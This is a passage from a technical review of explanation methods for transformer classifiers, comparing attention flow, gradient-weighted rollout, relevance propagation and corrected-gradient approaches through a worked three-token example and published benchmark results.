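| P and Q | 0.7 |
| P and CLS | 1 |
| Q and CLS | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

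P adds 0.55 if it joins first, 0.15 if it joins after Q alone, and nothing if Q and CLS have both joined. Averaging each one's contribution over the six possible orders gives 0.275 for P, 0.275 for Q and 0.45 for CLS. These are the Shapley values of the game in which the flow can adjust, and they differ from the separate flows of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.6.

Computing the flow only once doesn't solve the problem, because a maximum flow to all inputs together can be split among them in many ways. In the three-token network, the total is always 1, but P's share can be anything from 0 to 0.55, and so can Q's. Rollout's split is one of the valid ones. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the general objection that Shapley values are unique for a given game, so scores that depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returns can't be Shapley values.

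Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' separately computed flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they call the result trivial. Any scores are Shapley values if a coalition's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, including the rollout scores that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say cannot be Shapley values. Their argument against rollout assumes that the attention paid to a removed token moves to the others, but they recompute nothing in their game for flow. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer flow to rollout.

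A more basic problem is that the payoff is an amount of flow, not the classifier's score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but take it to reflect the model's confidence. But when the flow starts from CLS alone, the total is 1 for every input, so it can't reflect confidence. Metzger and colleagues give an example where flow and influence differ greatly. RoBERTa, a language model trained here to judge sentiment, gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji reduced this to 10% and made "positive" the most likely label, yet "killer" still had the highest flow of any word and the emoji had little.

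### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the maximum flow problem but change the solver and the capacities. Their solver adds a small term to the total flow that it maximizes:

μ Σ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

Here fₑ is the flow on edge e, uₑ is its capacity, and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, so the solver avoids both extremes and only one solution remains. On the three-token graph, with μ close to zero, this gives about 0.30 to P, 0.27 to Q and 0.43 to CLS. The result happens to be close to rollout's 0.305 and 0.275, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that their scores are Shapley values, but the proof again relies on computing the flow once and summing the players' shares, so it adds little beyond uniqueness.

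Besides plain attention weights, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht try two new capacities that use the class score: the gradient of the score with respect to each weight, and the product of weight and gradient. In both cases they set negative values to zero and average over heads. They don't add the identity matrix, so these graphs have no edges for the residual connection. Gradients can differ in scale between layers, and the layer with the least capacity then limits the flow through the whole network.

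In the three-token network, the product for each attention weight is the amount of the output that passes through it. Position P attends to patch Q with a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, Q has the value 2, and P enters the output with a factor of 0.7, so the capacity is 0.8 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.12. With all capacities set this way, the maximum flow is 1.62. More than one flow reaches this maximum, and Q's share ranges from 79% to 90% among them. The method correctly ranks Q first, unlike rollout and plain flow, but it overstates Q's true share of 64% because the graph leaves out the residual connection.

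Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the methods on BERT models for five text classification datasets. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means the method found tokens the model relied on.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
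| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Flow with plain attention weights beats rollout on four of the five datasets. This version omits the identity matrix used in the 2020 method and lets flow start from every final token instead of CLS alone. In the one sentence that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht examine closely, plain flow spreads the scores almost evenly and does not highlight the word "smart", which the gradient versions highlight. Plain flow also beats rollout on four datasets in the reverse test, which masks the lowest-scoring tokens first. For the fifth,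 Amazon, the published values for plain flow are identical to those of the main test and very different from those of every other method, so they are probably a copying error.

Multiplying weights by gradients gives the best result of all fourteen methods on every dataset except Yelp, where it comes third. Its lead over the next best existing method is large on IMDB (0.498 against 0.371) but only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. Since the solver stays the same, the improvement over plain flow comes from the capacities. The comparison doesn't include a method that multiplies the same gradient-weighted maps across layers. The closest method, from Chefer and colleagues, multiplies maps built from gradients and relevance scores. It does worse on all five datasets, but it differs in both the maps and how it combines them. It is therefore unclear whether maximum flow is worth the computation it requires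 once the weights take the class into account.

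## Weighting attention by gradients before multiplying it

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht improved attention flow by building the class score into its capacities. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had made a similar change to rollout in 2020. Both groups agree that an explanation should follow attention through every layer, but think attention weights are the wrong numbers to multiply. Chefer and colleagues object that these weights don't reflect the class or the sign of a contribution.

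The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is positive if a slightly larger weight would raise the score and negative if it would lower it. Each class has its own gradients, so they show how a weight affects a particular class, which the attention weights alone do not.

### Relevance times gradient

The first method that Chefer and colleagues proposed replaces each attention weight with the product of its gradient and its relevance. Relevance propagation computes the relevance by passing the class score backwards through every operation, under rules meant to preserve its total. The method then sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does.

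Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base by removing pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and recording how the model's accuracy falls. They measured the area under the accuracy curve, which for a good heatmap is small when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and large when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. On the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs, these areas were 17.03 and 54.16 for the method, compared with 20.05 and 53.10 for rollout.

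Chefer and colleagues also ran a version that skips the multiplication and uses only the layer nearest the output. It scored 18.01 and 52.43, so in the first test, using a single layer gave about two thirds of the improvement over rollout. They conclude that the advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication, because the single-layer version also discards eleven layers that a plain sum would have kept.

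### Gradient-weighted rollout

Relevance propagation needs custom code for every operation in the network. In the 2021 paper on Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), Chefer, again with Gur and Wolf, drops it and puts the attention weight itself in its place. For each layer l, the method computes

Bₗ = mean over heads of (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺

Here ∇Aₗ is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to the attention map, ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. A table R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer from first to last updates it:

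R ← R + Bₗ R

After twelve layers, R equals the product (I + B₁₂) … (I + B₁), and the heatmap comes from its CLS row, as in rollout. Unlike rollout, this method doesn't rescale every row to sum to 1, so the identity matrix always has weight 1 and the entries of Bₗ stay as large or small as the gradients make them.

In the three-token network, each entry is again the amount of the output that passes through that attention weight, such as 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96 for CLS reading position P in layer 2. The gradient-weighted maps are:

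| Token that reads | from CLS | from P | from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| P, layer 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.12 |
| Q, layer 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.18 | 1.96 | 0.38 |

Adding the identity matrix and multiplying gives P a score of 2.67 and Q a score of 3.49. The true contributions are 1.22 for P and 2.20 for Q, so gradient-weighted rollout correctly ranks Q first, whereas plain rollout puts P slightly ahead. Gradient-weighted rollout gives Q 57% of the total, compared with its true share of 64%.

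The map is class-specific because the gradients are. For a second class whose score is the negative of the output, every gradient is zero or negative, so both maps become zero, R remains the identity matrix, and both patches score 0. These scores are correct in that nothing in the image supports the second class, but they don't show that Q counts against it more than P does.

On ViT-Base, Chefer's tests compare explanations of the class the model predicted with explanations of the true class:

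| Method | Class explained | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | same map for all | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance × gradient | predicted | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Relevance × gradient | true | 16.04 | 55.04 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | predicted | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | true | 16.72 | 55.67 |

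Both methods score better when they explain the true class rather than the predicted one, so their maps change with the class. The gains are small, partly because the two classes are the same whenever the model is right. The table also supports Chefer's decision to drop relevance propagation, since each method scores better on one of the two tests, by less than one point.

### Which gradients to keep

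Discarding negative values before averaging brings back some of the fault that Chefer and colleagues found in rollout. If one head contributes +0.3 to the score through a patch and another contributes −0.3, the two cancel in the network, but the method records an average of 0.15. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) observe in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that, in pictures with two animals, gradient-weighted rollout often gives some positive credit to the animal the user didn't ask about. The cancellation that the method misses may help explain this.

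Cui and colleagues tried two alternatives and kept the rest of the method unchanged. When they used the absolute value of the gradient, the map was no longer class-specific and highlighted all the objects the model had learned to recognize. The signed gradient gave positive scores to the chosen animal and negative scores to the other animal, but in pictures with only one object, it failed to cover the whole object. To fix this, they place a picture of another class next to the image.

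They then tested the signed version on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each joined to a picture of a zebra. It did about as well as gradient-weighted rollout when they removed the highest-scoring patches first, and clearly better when they removed the lowest-scoring first. Cui and colleagues explain that in the second case the signed version removes the zebra first, which initially raises the model's accuracy on the original class. The added zebra guarantees something to rank below zero, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

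*Gradient Rollout*, as *BEE* (2024) defines it, keeps negative values, which some other versions of the method remove. This creates a problem if the multiplication has much effect, because two negative entries multiply to a positive one, so evidence against the class in two layers would count as support for it.

Users can also choose a different score to differentiate. The raw class score doesn't depend on competing classes, whereas the probability after softmax rises only if the class's score increases relative to the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) applied a contrastive version based on softmax to ViTs and found the maps more detailed. However, the contrastive maps resembled the ordinary ones when one class dominated and many others had probabilities of about 5%. These conclusions are based on visual inspection of example maps.

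### Multiplying contributions

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that the final multiplication in gradient-weighted rollout has no sensible interpretation. In ordinary rollout, attention weights are proportions, and multiplying them gives another proportion. A weight multiplied by its gradient is instead an amount of the class score.

Cui and Fan illustrate this with a model that predicts an object's length in metres. Each gradient-weighted entry is then also in metres. Multiplying entries from two layers gives square metres, and multiplying entries from three gives cubic metres. The method adds all of these together. For three layers, the product expands to

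(I + B₃)(I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + (B₁ + B₂ + B₃) + (B₃B₂ + B₃B₁ + B₂B₁) + B₃B₂B₁

The identity matrix affects only the score of CLS itself. The next bracket contains the first-order terms, which are the sum of the contributions in each layer. All the remaining terms are higher-order products of these contributions.

The argument treats each entry as an exact contribution, which requires a linear network with no constant terms. In a real ViT, normalization and other nonlinear steps make each entry an approximate contribution. Cui and Fan consider this approximation a second source of error in the method, but the units don't match whether the contributions are exact or approximate.

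Cui and Fan attribute the method's good results to the small entries in its gradient-weighted maps. They computed these maps in ViT-Base for 5,000 ImageNet images, which gave 2.33 billion entries with an average of 0.0000212. Only about 0.2% reached 0.001, and four reached 1. Multiplying such small numbers makes them far smaller, so Cui and Fan conclude that the higher-order terms almost vanish and that the method in effect adds up the layers' maps.

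This doesn't follow from the average alone, because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 197 products and twelve layers form 66 pairs. If the contributions were spread evenly over the rows, each row would sum to about 0.0042, and all higher-order terms together would be about 2% of the first-order terms, but the contributions are uneven. In the last layer, for instance, only the CLS row can affect the output, so all other rows are zero.

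The higher-order terms also come out small partly because the estimate averages the heads, which is a convention. The network adds the heads' contributions together, so averaging understates a layer's contribution by a factor of twelve. Summing them gives an estimate of about 33% instead of 2%.

Cui and Fan's perturbation check is more direct evidence. They removed tokens from images in the order given by gradient-weighted rollout, then in the order given by the first-order terms alone, and obtained nearly identical curves. They consider perturbation tests a poor measure of quality and use this one only to show that the two methods are close. Curves averaged over many images could still hide differences in individual heatmaps, but the higher-order terms are unlikely to have much influence on ViT-Base in general.

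If so, gradient-weighted rollout does little to trace attention through the layers. Plain rollout assumes that information moves by attention in six of twelve layers on average. With gradient weighting, almost all the weight falls on terms with a single attention step, the one in which CLS attends to a position. The other 196 rows of each attention map, which record how patches mix with each other, have almost no effect on the heatmap. The method then closely resembles *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021), a method for text models that averages gradient-weighted attention over the layers without multiplying the layers together. Bousselham and colleagues designed LeGrad to treat each layer separately.

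Cui and Fan suggest that researchers may need to re-examine applications of the method, which range from prostate ultrasound to fake audio detection. Their preprint dates from September 2026 and seems to have no published reply yet. Four months earlier, their paper with Chen had used the same multiplication with signed gradients. If the higher-order terms are negligible, this would have done little harm, because products of two negative entries would barely affect the result.

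### When the ranking depends on the scale

The higher-order terms can be large, as Cui and Fan show with a network of three layers and three tokens. With inputs of about 0.01 to 0.03, the higher-order terms are between 2% and 3% of the first-order terms for both patches. With inputs 10,000 times larger and the same attention weights, the higher-order terms are more than 10,000 times the first-order terms. The same patch scores higher in both cases, but its lead grows from 6% to 79%.

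In the report's three-token network, the order changes too:

| Part of the score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Layer 2 | 1.96 | 0.38 |
| Sum of first-order terms | 2.32 | 1.10 |
| Layer 2 × layer 1 | 0.35 | 2.39 |
| Full product | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| True contribution | 1.22 | 2.20 |

P's first-order terms are more than twice Q's, and Q ranks first only because of the multiplied term. If both inputs shrink by the same factor and the attention weights stay fixed, the first-order terms shrink by that factor and the multiplied term by its square, so P overtakes Q when the inputs fall below about 0.60 times their original size.

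| Inputs multiplied by | P | Q | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.67 | 3.49 | 57% |
| 10 | 57.9 | 249.6 | 81% |

Q's true share is 64% at every scale. Rescaling the class score has the same effect as rescaling the inputs. Halving every class score halves the gradients but leaves the predicted class unchanged. P then scores 1.25 and Q scores 1.15, so P now ranks first. A heatmap meant to show which patch mattered more should not depend on the choice of scale.

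The first-order terms don't have this problem, and in this network they add up exactly to the output of 3.42. But they split the output by the position CLS read each part from, not by the patch each part originally came from. Of the 1.96 that CLS reads from position P in layer 2, 1.12 originally came from patch Q, yet the first-order terms assign all 1.96 to P. The multiplied term does assign credit to Q, but the amount is wrong because it multiplies 1.96 by 1.12, although the 1.12 is already part of the 1.96.

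Multiplication can give the right result if one factor is an amount and the other is a proportion. Between the layers, CLS, position P and position Q supply 1.08, 1.96 and 0.38 of the output, including what CLS carries over in its residual stream. The proportions of these amounts that come from patch Q are 0.72/1.08, 1.12/1.96 and 0.36/0.38. Multiplying each amount by its proportion and adding the results gives 2.20 for patch Q, and the same calculation gives 1.22 for patch P. Cui and Fan's objection therefore applies to multiplying amounts by amounts, but not to tracing itself.

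### Models with two kinds of token

Chefer noticed that the gradients make the entries small, but corrected for it only in transformers with two sets of tokens that attend to each other. LXMERT, which answers questions about images, has one set for words and one for image regions. DETR, an object detector, has one set for the image and one for the objects it may find. The method rescales each row of the accumulated scores to sum to 1 before multiplying them into the attention between the two sets. A ViT has only one set, so the method never applies this correction to it.

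In the supplement to the 2021 paper, Chefer tests what each step contributes. For DETR, the test turns heatmaps into object outlines and scores them against outlines drawn by people, using average precision (higher is better).

| Version | Average precision on DETR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 13.1 |
| Without rescaling | 11.7 |
| Without multiplying by earlier self-attention | 11.5 |
| Only the newest product, without adding earlier scores | 0.1 |

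The best competing method scored 7.2, so multiplying by earlier self-attention accounts for 1.6 points of the 5.9-point lead. On LXMERT, leaving out this multiplication made the image results slightly worse in one perturbation test and slightly better in the other.

Keeping only the newest product makes the ranking of image regions uninformative. On LXMERT, this version scored 60.40 when the highest-ranked regions were removed first and 60.41 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. This fits Cui and Fan's view that the useful part of the method is the addition across layers.

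Cui and Fan also found that entries averaged 0.00018 in LXMERT and 0.000003 in DETR. But the rescaling makes the accumulated scores large again before the method multiplies them, so the product isn't necessarily small even when the entries are. DETR also had 1,025 entries of 1 or more across 5,000 images, and products of such entries don't shrink. The claim that the method amounts to a sum over layers is therefore best supported for models like ViT-Base.

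### Cumulative asset holdings

As an alternative, Cui and Fan propose cumulative asset holdings (CAH). They compare the patches to members of a clan whose assets add up to the class score. CLS joins with nothing. In each layer, the members exchange assets, and after the last layer, CLS owns everything. A patch's score is the sum of what its position holds before each attention layer:

CAHᵢ = Σₗ IGᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

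IGᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the contribution that integrated gradients assigns to the token at position i as it enters layer l. This method averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. An input can therefore receive a nonzero contribution even when the score has levelled off and the gradient at the actual input is zero. Cui and Fan apply the method to tokens because they see no valid way to vary an attention map alone, since the map depends on the same tokens that supply the values.

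CAH adds amounts in the same unit, and rescaling the class score multiplies every patch's holdings by the same factor. In the three-token network, P holds 1.22 at the input and 1.96 before layer 2, for a total of 3.18. Q holds 2.20 and then 0.38, for a total of 2.58. CAH therefore ranks P first, although Q contributes 64% of the output. It credits position P with content that came from patch Q, and it gives less credit to content that CLS picks up early, because the patch holds that content for fewer layers.

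Cui and Fan judge CAH only by how far the sum of the integrated gradients in each layer is from the change in the class score. In the three-token network, this difference is zero in both layers, so the measure can't detect the wrong ranking. They sum over the layers because CLS already holds part of the patches' content in later layers, so it is hard to divide the whole score among the patches using any one of those layers. But they also say that CLS holds almost nothing at the input, and in the three-token network, what the patches hold there is exactly their true contributions, 1.22 and 2.20.

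## Tracing values and relevance through the whole block

In the three-token network, multiplying amounts by proportions gives the true contributions, 1.22 for P and 2.20 for Q. Attention weights alone don't give the right proportions in a real ViT, because each layer also transforms the tokens before averaging them, adds the result to the residual stream, normalizes it and passes it through an MLP. The strongest case for tracing comes from methods that account for these steps and follow what tokens add to the residual stream.

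### How much a token writes

After one attention head applies its value and output matrices, the token at position j becomes the vector ẽⱼ. Position i then receives the sum of Aᵢⱼẽⱼ over all positions j, so position j contributes a vector of length Aᵢⱼ‖ẽⱼ‖. Suppose CLS attends to P with weight 0.7 and to Q with weight 0.3, and their transformed tokens have lengths 0.5 and 4. P's contribution then has length 0.35 and Q's has length 1.2, so Q contributes over three times as much as P despite having less than half the attention weight.

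Researchers first used this idea on text models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI, which includes the residual connection and normalization in each layer's measurement and then combines the layers.

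Scoring vectors by length alone can still mislead, because it ignores direction. Two vectors of length 3 that point in opposite directions cancel when the layer adds them, yet each gets a score of 3.

### Length and direction in Vision Transformers

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, applied the idea to ViTs with a method called TokenTM. It extends gradient-weighted rollout with a weight for every token, based on how the layer changes the token's length and direction:

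wⱼ = (‖ẽⱼ‖ / ‖eⱼ‖) × exp(cos(eⱼ, ẽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(eₖ, ẽₖ))

Here eⱼ is the token before the transformation, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The exponential keeps the weight positive. With W as the diagonal table of these weights, the table for an attention step is

U = I + mean over heads of ((∇A)⁺ ⊙ (A W))

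The MLP doesn't move information between positions, so its table is I + W. TokenTM starts from a diagonal table C⁰ that holds the lengths of the input tokens, multiplies it by the tables of all the steps in order, and uses the CLS row of the product as the heatmap.

Starting from the input lengths addresses a weakness of rollout, which ranked P above Q in the three-token network because it didn't account for the size of the inputs.

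The rest of the formula is harder to justify, because the gradient already depends on the transformed token ẽⱼ. If an attention weight Aᵢⱼ rises slightly, position i receives slightly more of ẽⱼ. The gradient is therefore larger when ẽⱼ is longer, and its sign depends on whether ẽⱼ points towards or away from the chosen class. Multiplying by the length again counts the length twice. In the three-token network, gradient-weighted rollout with the input lengths gives P 2.67 and Q 6.97, so Q's share rises to 72%, while its true share is 64%.

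The direction factor compares a token only with its own earlier state. A layer that turns a patch token into strong evidence for a class may change the token's direction completely, and the formula then lowers the token's weight. The factors also sum to 1 over all tokens, so they average 1/197 in ViT-Base. If the MLP's output has the same norm as its input, the MLP's table raises a token's score by only about half a percent. These factors also shrink the products of several layers even more than the gradients do.

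Wu and colleagues tested each part on ViT-Base with ImageNet images. The simplest version applies gradient-weighted attention only to the input tokens. The last column shows how many pixels the heatmap correctly assigns to object or background.

| Version | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens only | 31.95 | 44.92 | 52.94% |
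| All layers | 16.98 | 55.25 | 76.30% |
| All layers, with length | 16.28 | 55.03 | 77.50% |
| All layers, with length and direction | 16.18 | 55.42 | 78.22% |

Combining the layers accounts for about 95% of the improvement in the first test and 92% of the improvement in pixel accuracy. Length and direction contribute little, as expected if the gradient already contains most of that information. In a separate experiment, the multiplication stopped after the first three, six or nine layers. The results improved as more layers were included, and adding the last three produced the largest gain in pixel accuracy, from 70.46% to 78.22%.

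### Relevance propagation, operation by operation

Relevance propagation (LRP) deals with cancellation and direction by working with individual numbers instead of vector lengths. As it passes the class score backwards, its rules aim for conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l − 1) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l)

The calculation with amounts and proportions in the three-token network is an example of LRP with fixed attention weights.

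According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer implementations applied the rules only inside attention and left out the MLP. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues set out to cover every operation. They also object to the relevance-times-gradient method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which they say approximates an average of squared relevance. Cui and Fan later raised a similar objection to multiplying contributions by contributions.

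A linear layer computes each output zⱼ as a weighted sum of inputs. The basic rule gives each input the same fraction of the relevance as it supplied of the output:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If the layer also adds a constant, called a bias, a fraction of the relevance goes to the bias and doesn't reach the image. An activation function such as the GELU in the MLP has one input for each output, so all of an output's relevance passes to its input.

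The product of attention weights and values is harder to handle because both factors depend on the tokens. Applying the linear rule separately to each factor would give each the full relevance and double the total. Achtibat and colleagues instead give each factor half, a split they derive from Shapley values with a reference of zero. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so the two contribute equally.

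The equal split is a convention about what counts as a contribution. In the three-token network, it gives P 0.555 and Q 0.750, and the remaining 2.115 goes to the attention maps. Q's share of the relevance that reaches the patches falls to 57%. The attention maps in this network are fixed, so the relevance assigned to them stops there. In a real ViT, it continues through the queries and keys to the tokens that produced them.

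To get from the attention weights to the scores behind them, relevance must pass through the softmax. For scores xᵢ and resulting weights sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where R′ is the relevance on the weights. The rule comes from approximating the softmax by a straight line at the actual scores. Because the softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all scores are zero, Achtibat and colleagues argue that the approximation should include a constant term, which absorbs some relevance.

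The constant term can absorb a lot of relevance. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the relevance on these weights is 0.5 and 0.1. The first score receives −0.06 and the second receives 0, so the constant term receives the remaining 0.66. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, but it doesn't appear in the heatmap.

Forcing all the relevance back onto the scores causes a worse problem, because a score of zero can then receive relevance and an earlier step has to divide by that zero. In an example with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, this produced relevance values as large as 10¹⁵ in either direction, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

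*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax like this when speed matters, because it makes little difference to test results on standard ViTs. However, a patch that affects only where attention goes, without supplying any content, receives no relevance.

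Normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their spread. The subtraction is linear, and the method treats the divisor as a constant, so the relevance passes through the division unchanged. The ordinary linear approximation fails here because doubling every entry of a token leaves its normalized version almost unchanged. The slope in the token's own direction is therefore nearly zero, and with typical settings the approximation's constant term would absorb more than 99% of the relevance.

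### Adding to the residual stream

A residual addition is linear, with a weight of 1 on each input, so the linear rule applies. Suppose one entry of a token is 3, attention adds 1, and the sum of 4 has a relevance of 2. The old entry receives 3/4 of that relevance, or 1.5, and attention receives 0.5. The split depends on the image and the entry, whereas rollout fixes the residual share at 50% everywhere.

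Now suppose the entry is 10 and attention adds −9.9. The sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 2 splits into 200 for the old entry and −198 for attention. The total is still 2, but small changes in the image can cause very large changes in both parts. The parts may cancel if they later reach the same patch, but if they go to different patches, the heatmap shows strong evidence for and against the class, although the two together barely affected the score.

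The same thing happens in linear layers, which add up hundreds of terms of both signs. Achtibat and colleagues found that the resulting noise is much more visible in ViTs than in language models, and they use a modified rule for ViTs. For an output with a positive value, it gives input i the fraction

(zᵢⱼ + γ zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺)

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i adds to output j, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. With γ = 1, the terms 10 and −9.9 would receive relevance of about 3.96 and −1.96 instead of 200 and −198. The method applies this rule in the convolutional and linear layers outside attention, so it doesn't prevent cancellation in the residual additions.

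Modifying the linear rule matters more than the new attention rules, at least on ViT-B/16. The test measures the gap between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. Replacing the basic linear rule with the modified one raised the score of the simpler method, which treats attention as constant, from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP's full set of rules raised it only to 6.19. Some of the modified rule's gain in heatmap accuracy comes from deliberately departing from the proportions in which the inputs produced the output. The rule also requires tuning γ for each model and dataset.

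LRP has two practical advantages over rollout. It continues through the patch embedding to individual pixels, so the heatmap isn't limited to a 14 by 14 grid. It also assigns relevance to every intermediate neuron in the same backward pass, without a separate perturbed run for each token.

### Correcting the gradient

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, reach similar rules from a different starting point. They ask why multiplying gradient by input works well in many older image networks but poorly in transformers. In a network made only of linear layers, additions and piecewise linear activations, the products of gradient and input, including those for the biases, add up to the output. Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the image, so the gradient-input products no longer add up to the output.

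When a function multiplies or divides its inputs, the gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, but the gradient times the input no longer measures contribution. For x × y with x = 2 and y = 3, the output is 6 and the slopes are 3 and 2. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 6 + 6 = 12, twice the output. For x / y with x = 6 and y = 3, the output is 2, but the two products are 2 and −2, which sum to zero. Attention and gated activations involve multiplication, and normalization involves division.

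LibraGrad leaves the prediction unchanged and alters only the backward pass:

| Operation | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Splits in proportion to the terms, with γ in ViTs | Ordinary gradient |
| GELU activation | Passes all relevance through | Treats the gate as constant |
| Attention × value | Half to each factor | All through the values |
| Softmax | Straight-line approximation | Blocks the gradient |
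| Normalization | Treats the divisor as constant | Treats the divisor as constant |
| Residual addition | Splits in proportion to the terms | Ordinary gradient |

In the three-token network, multiplying the corrected gradient by the input gives 1.22 and 2.20 again. Mehri and colleagues measured how far the sum of the attributions falls short of the class score in real models. For ViT-L, the average gap was 11.0 for AttnLRP and 0.0 for LibraGrad combined with FullGrad, a method that also attributes part of the score to the biases. A zero gap confirms that the attributions add up to the class score, but not that each patch has the right share.

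They then removed corrections, individually and together, on EVA2-S, another ViT. The perturbation score, for which higher is better, was 71.7 with all corrections and 48.0 with none. It was 49.9 without the normalization correction and 61.2 without both the normalization and attention corrections, so correcting attention but not normalization made the result worse. Doubling in the products may partly offset the loss in normalization, in which case the corrections only work properly together. The GELU correction had almost no effect.

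The best results come from FullGrad+, which multiplies gradient by input at every layer, adds the results across layers, and includes the biases. On ViT-L, the corrected gradient scored 40.5 when applied only at the input and 62.4 in FullGrad+. In the same test, gradient-weighted rollout scored 51.8 without any correction. TokenTM, which was meant to improve on gradient-weighted rollout, scored slightly lower, at 50.0.

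This is awkward for the tracing position. The corrected gradient, applied at the input, traces the score back to the patches, whereas FullGrad+ also credits each position with what it holds in later layers. In the three-token network, FullGrad+ with LibraGrad gives the same scores as Cui and Fan's cumulative asset holdings, so it ranks the patches in the wrong order. Either the mixing of patches matters less in real ViTs than in the small network, or the noise in a full trace does more harm than the misplaced credit, or the perturbation test gives high scores for something other than correct contributions.

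Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialized explanation methods once gradients flow properly. Their results support this for the final step, since FullGrad+ also works on MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention. But the corrected backward pass still requires specialized knowledge, because it needs its own treatment of attention, gates and normalization.

### Following features instead of patches

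All these methods produce a heatmap, which shows where the evidence was but not what the network recognized there. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead follows learned features through the residual stream. A feature is a direction in the token vector that tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as green patches or round fruit.

The method finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each layer has its own dictionary, and an error term holds whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. For a feature u in one layer and a feature d in the next, the strength of their connection is

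I(u → d) = (gradient of class score with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the typical activation of u across the dataset. The class score here is relative to the average score of all classes. This avoids the unit problem of gradient-weighted rollout, because the formula multiplies one amount by rates of change and the result is an amount of the class score. The method selects the strongest features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that affect them most, and continues to the first layer. The resulting chain of features is called a circuit.

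For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained mostly green-colour features up to layer 5, round shapes at layer 6, round fruits at layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples at layer 9. The circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature. Such circuits can help correct a model. Switching off the misleading features found in seven classes made the model better at distinguishing the real object from an image with only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

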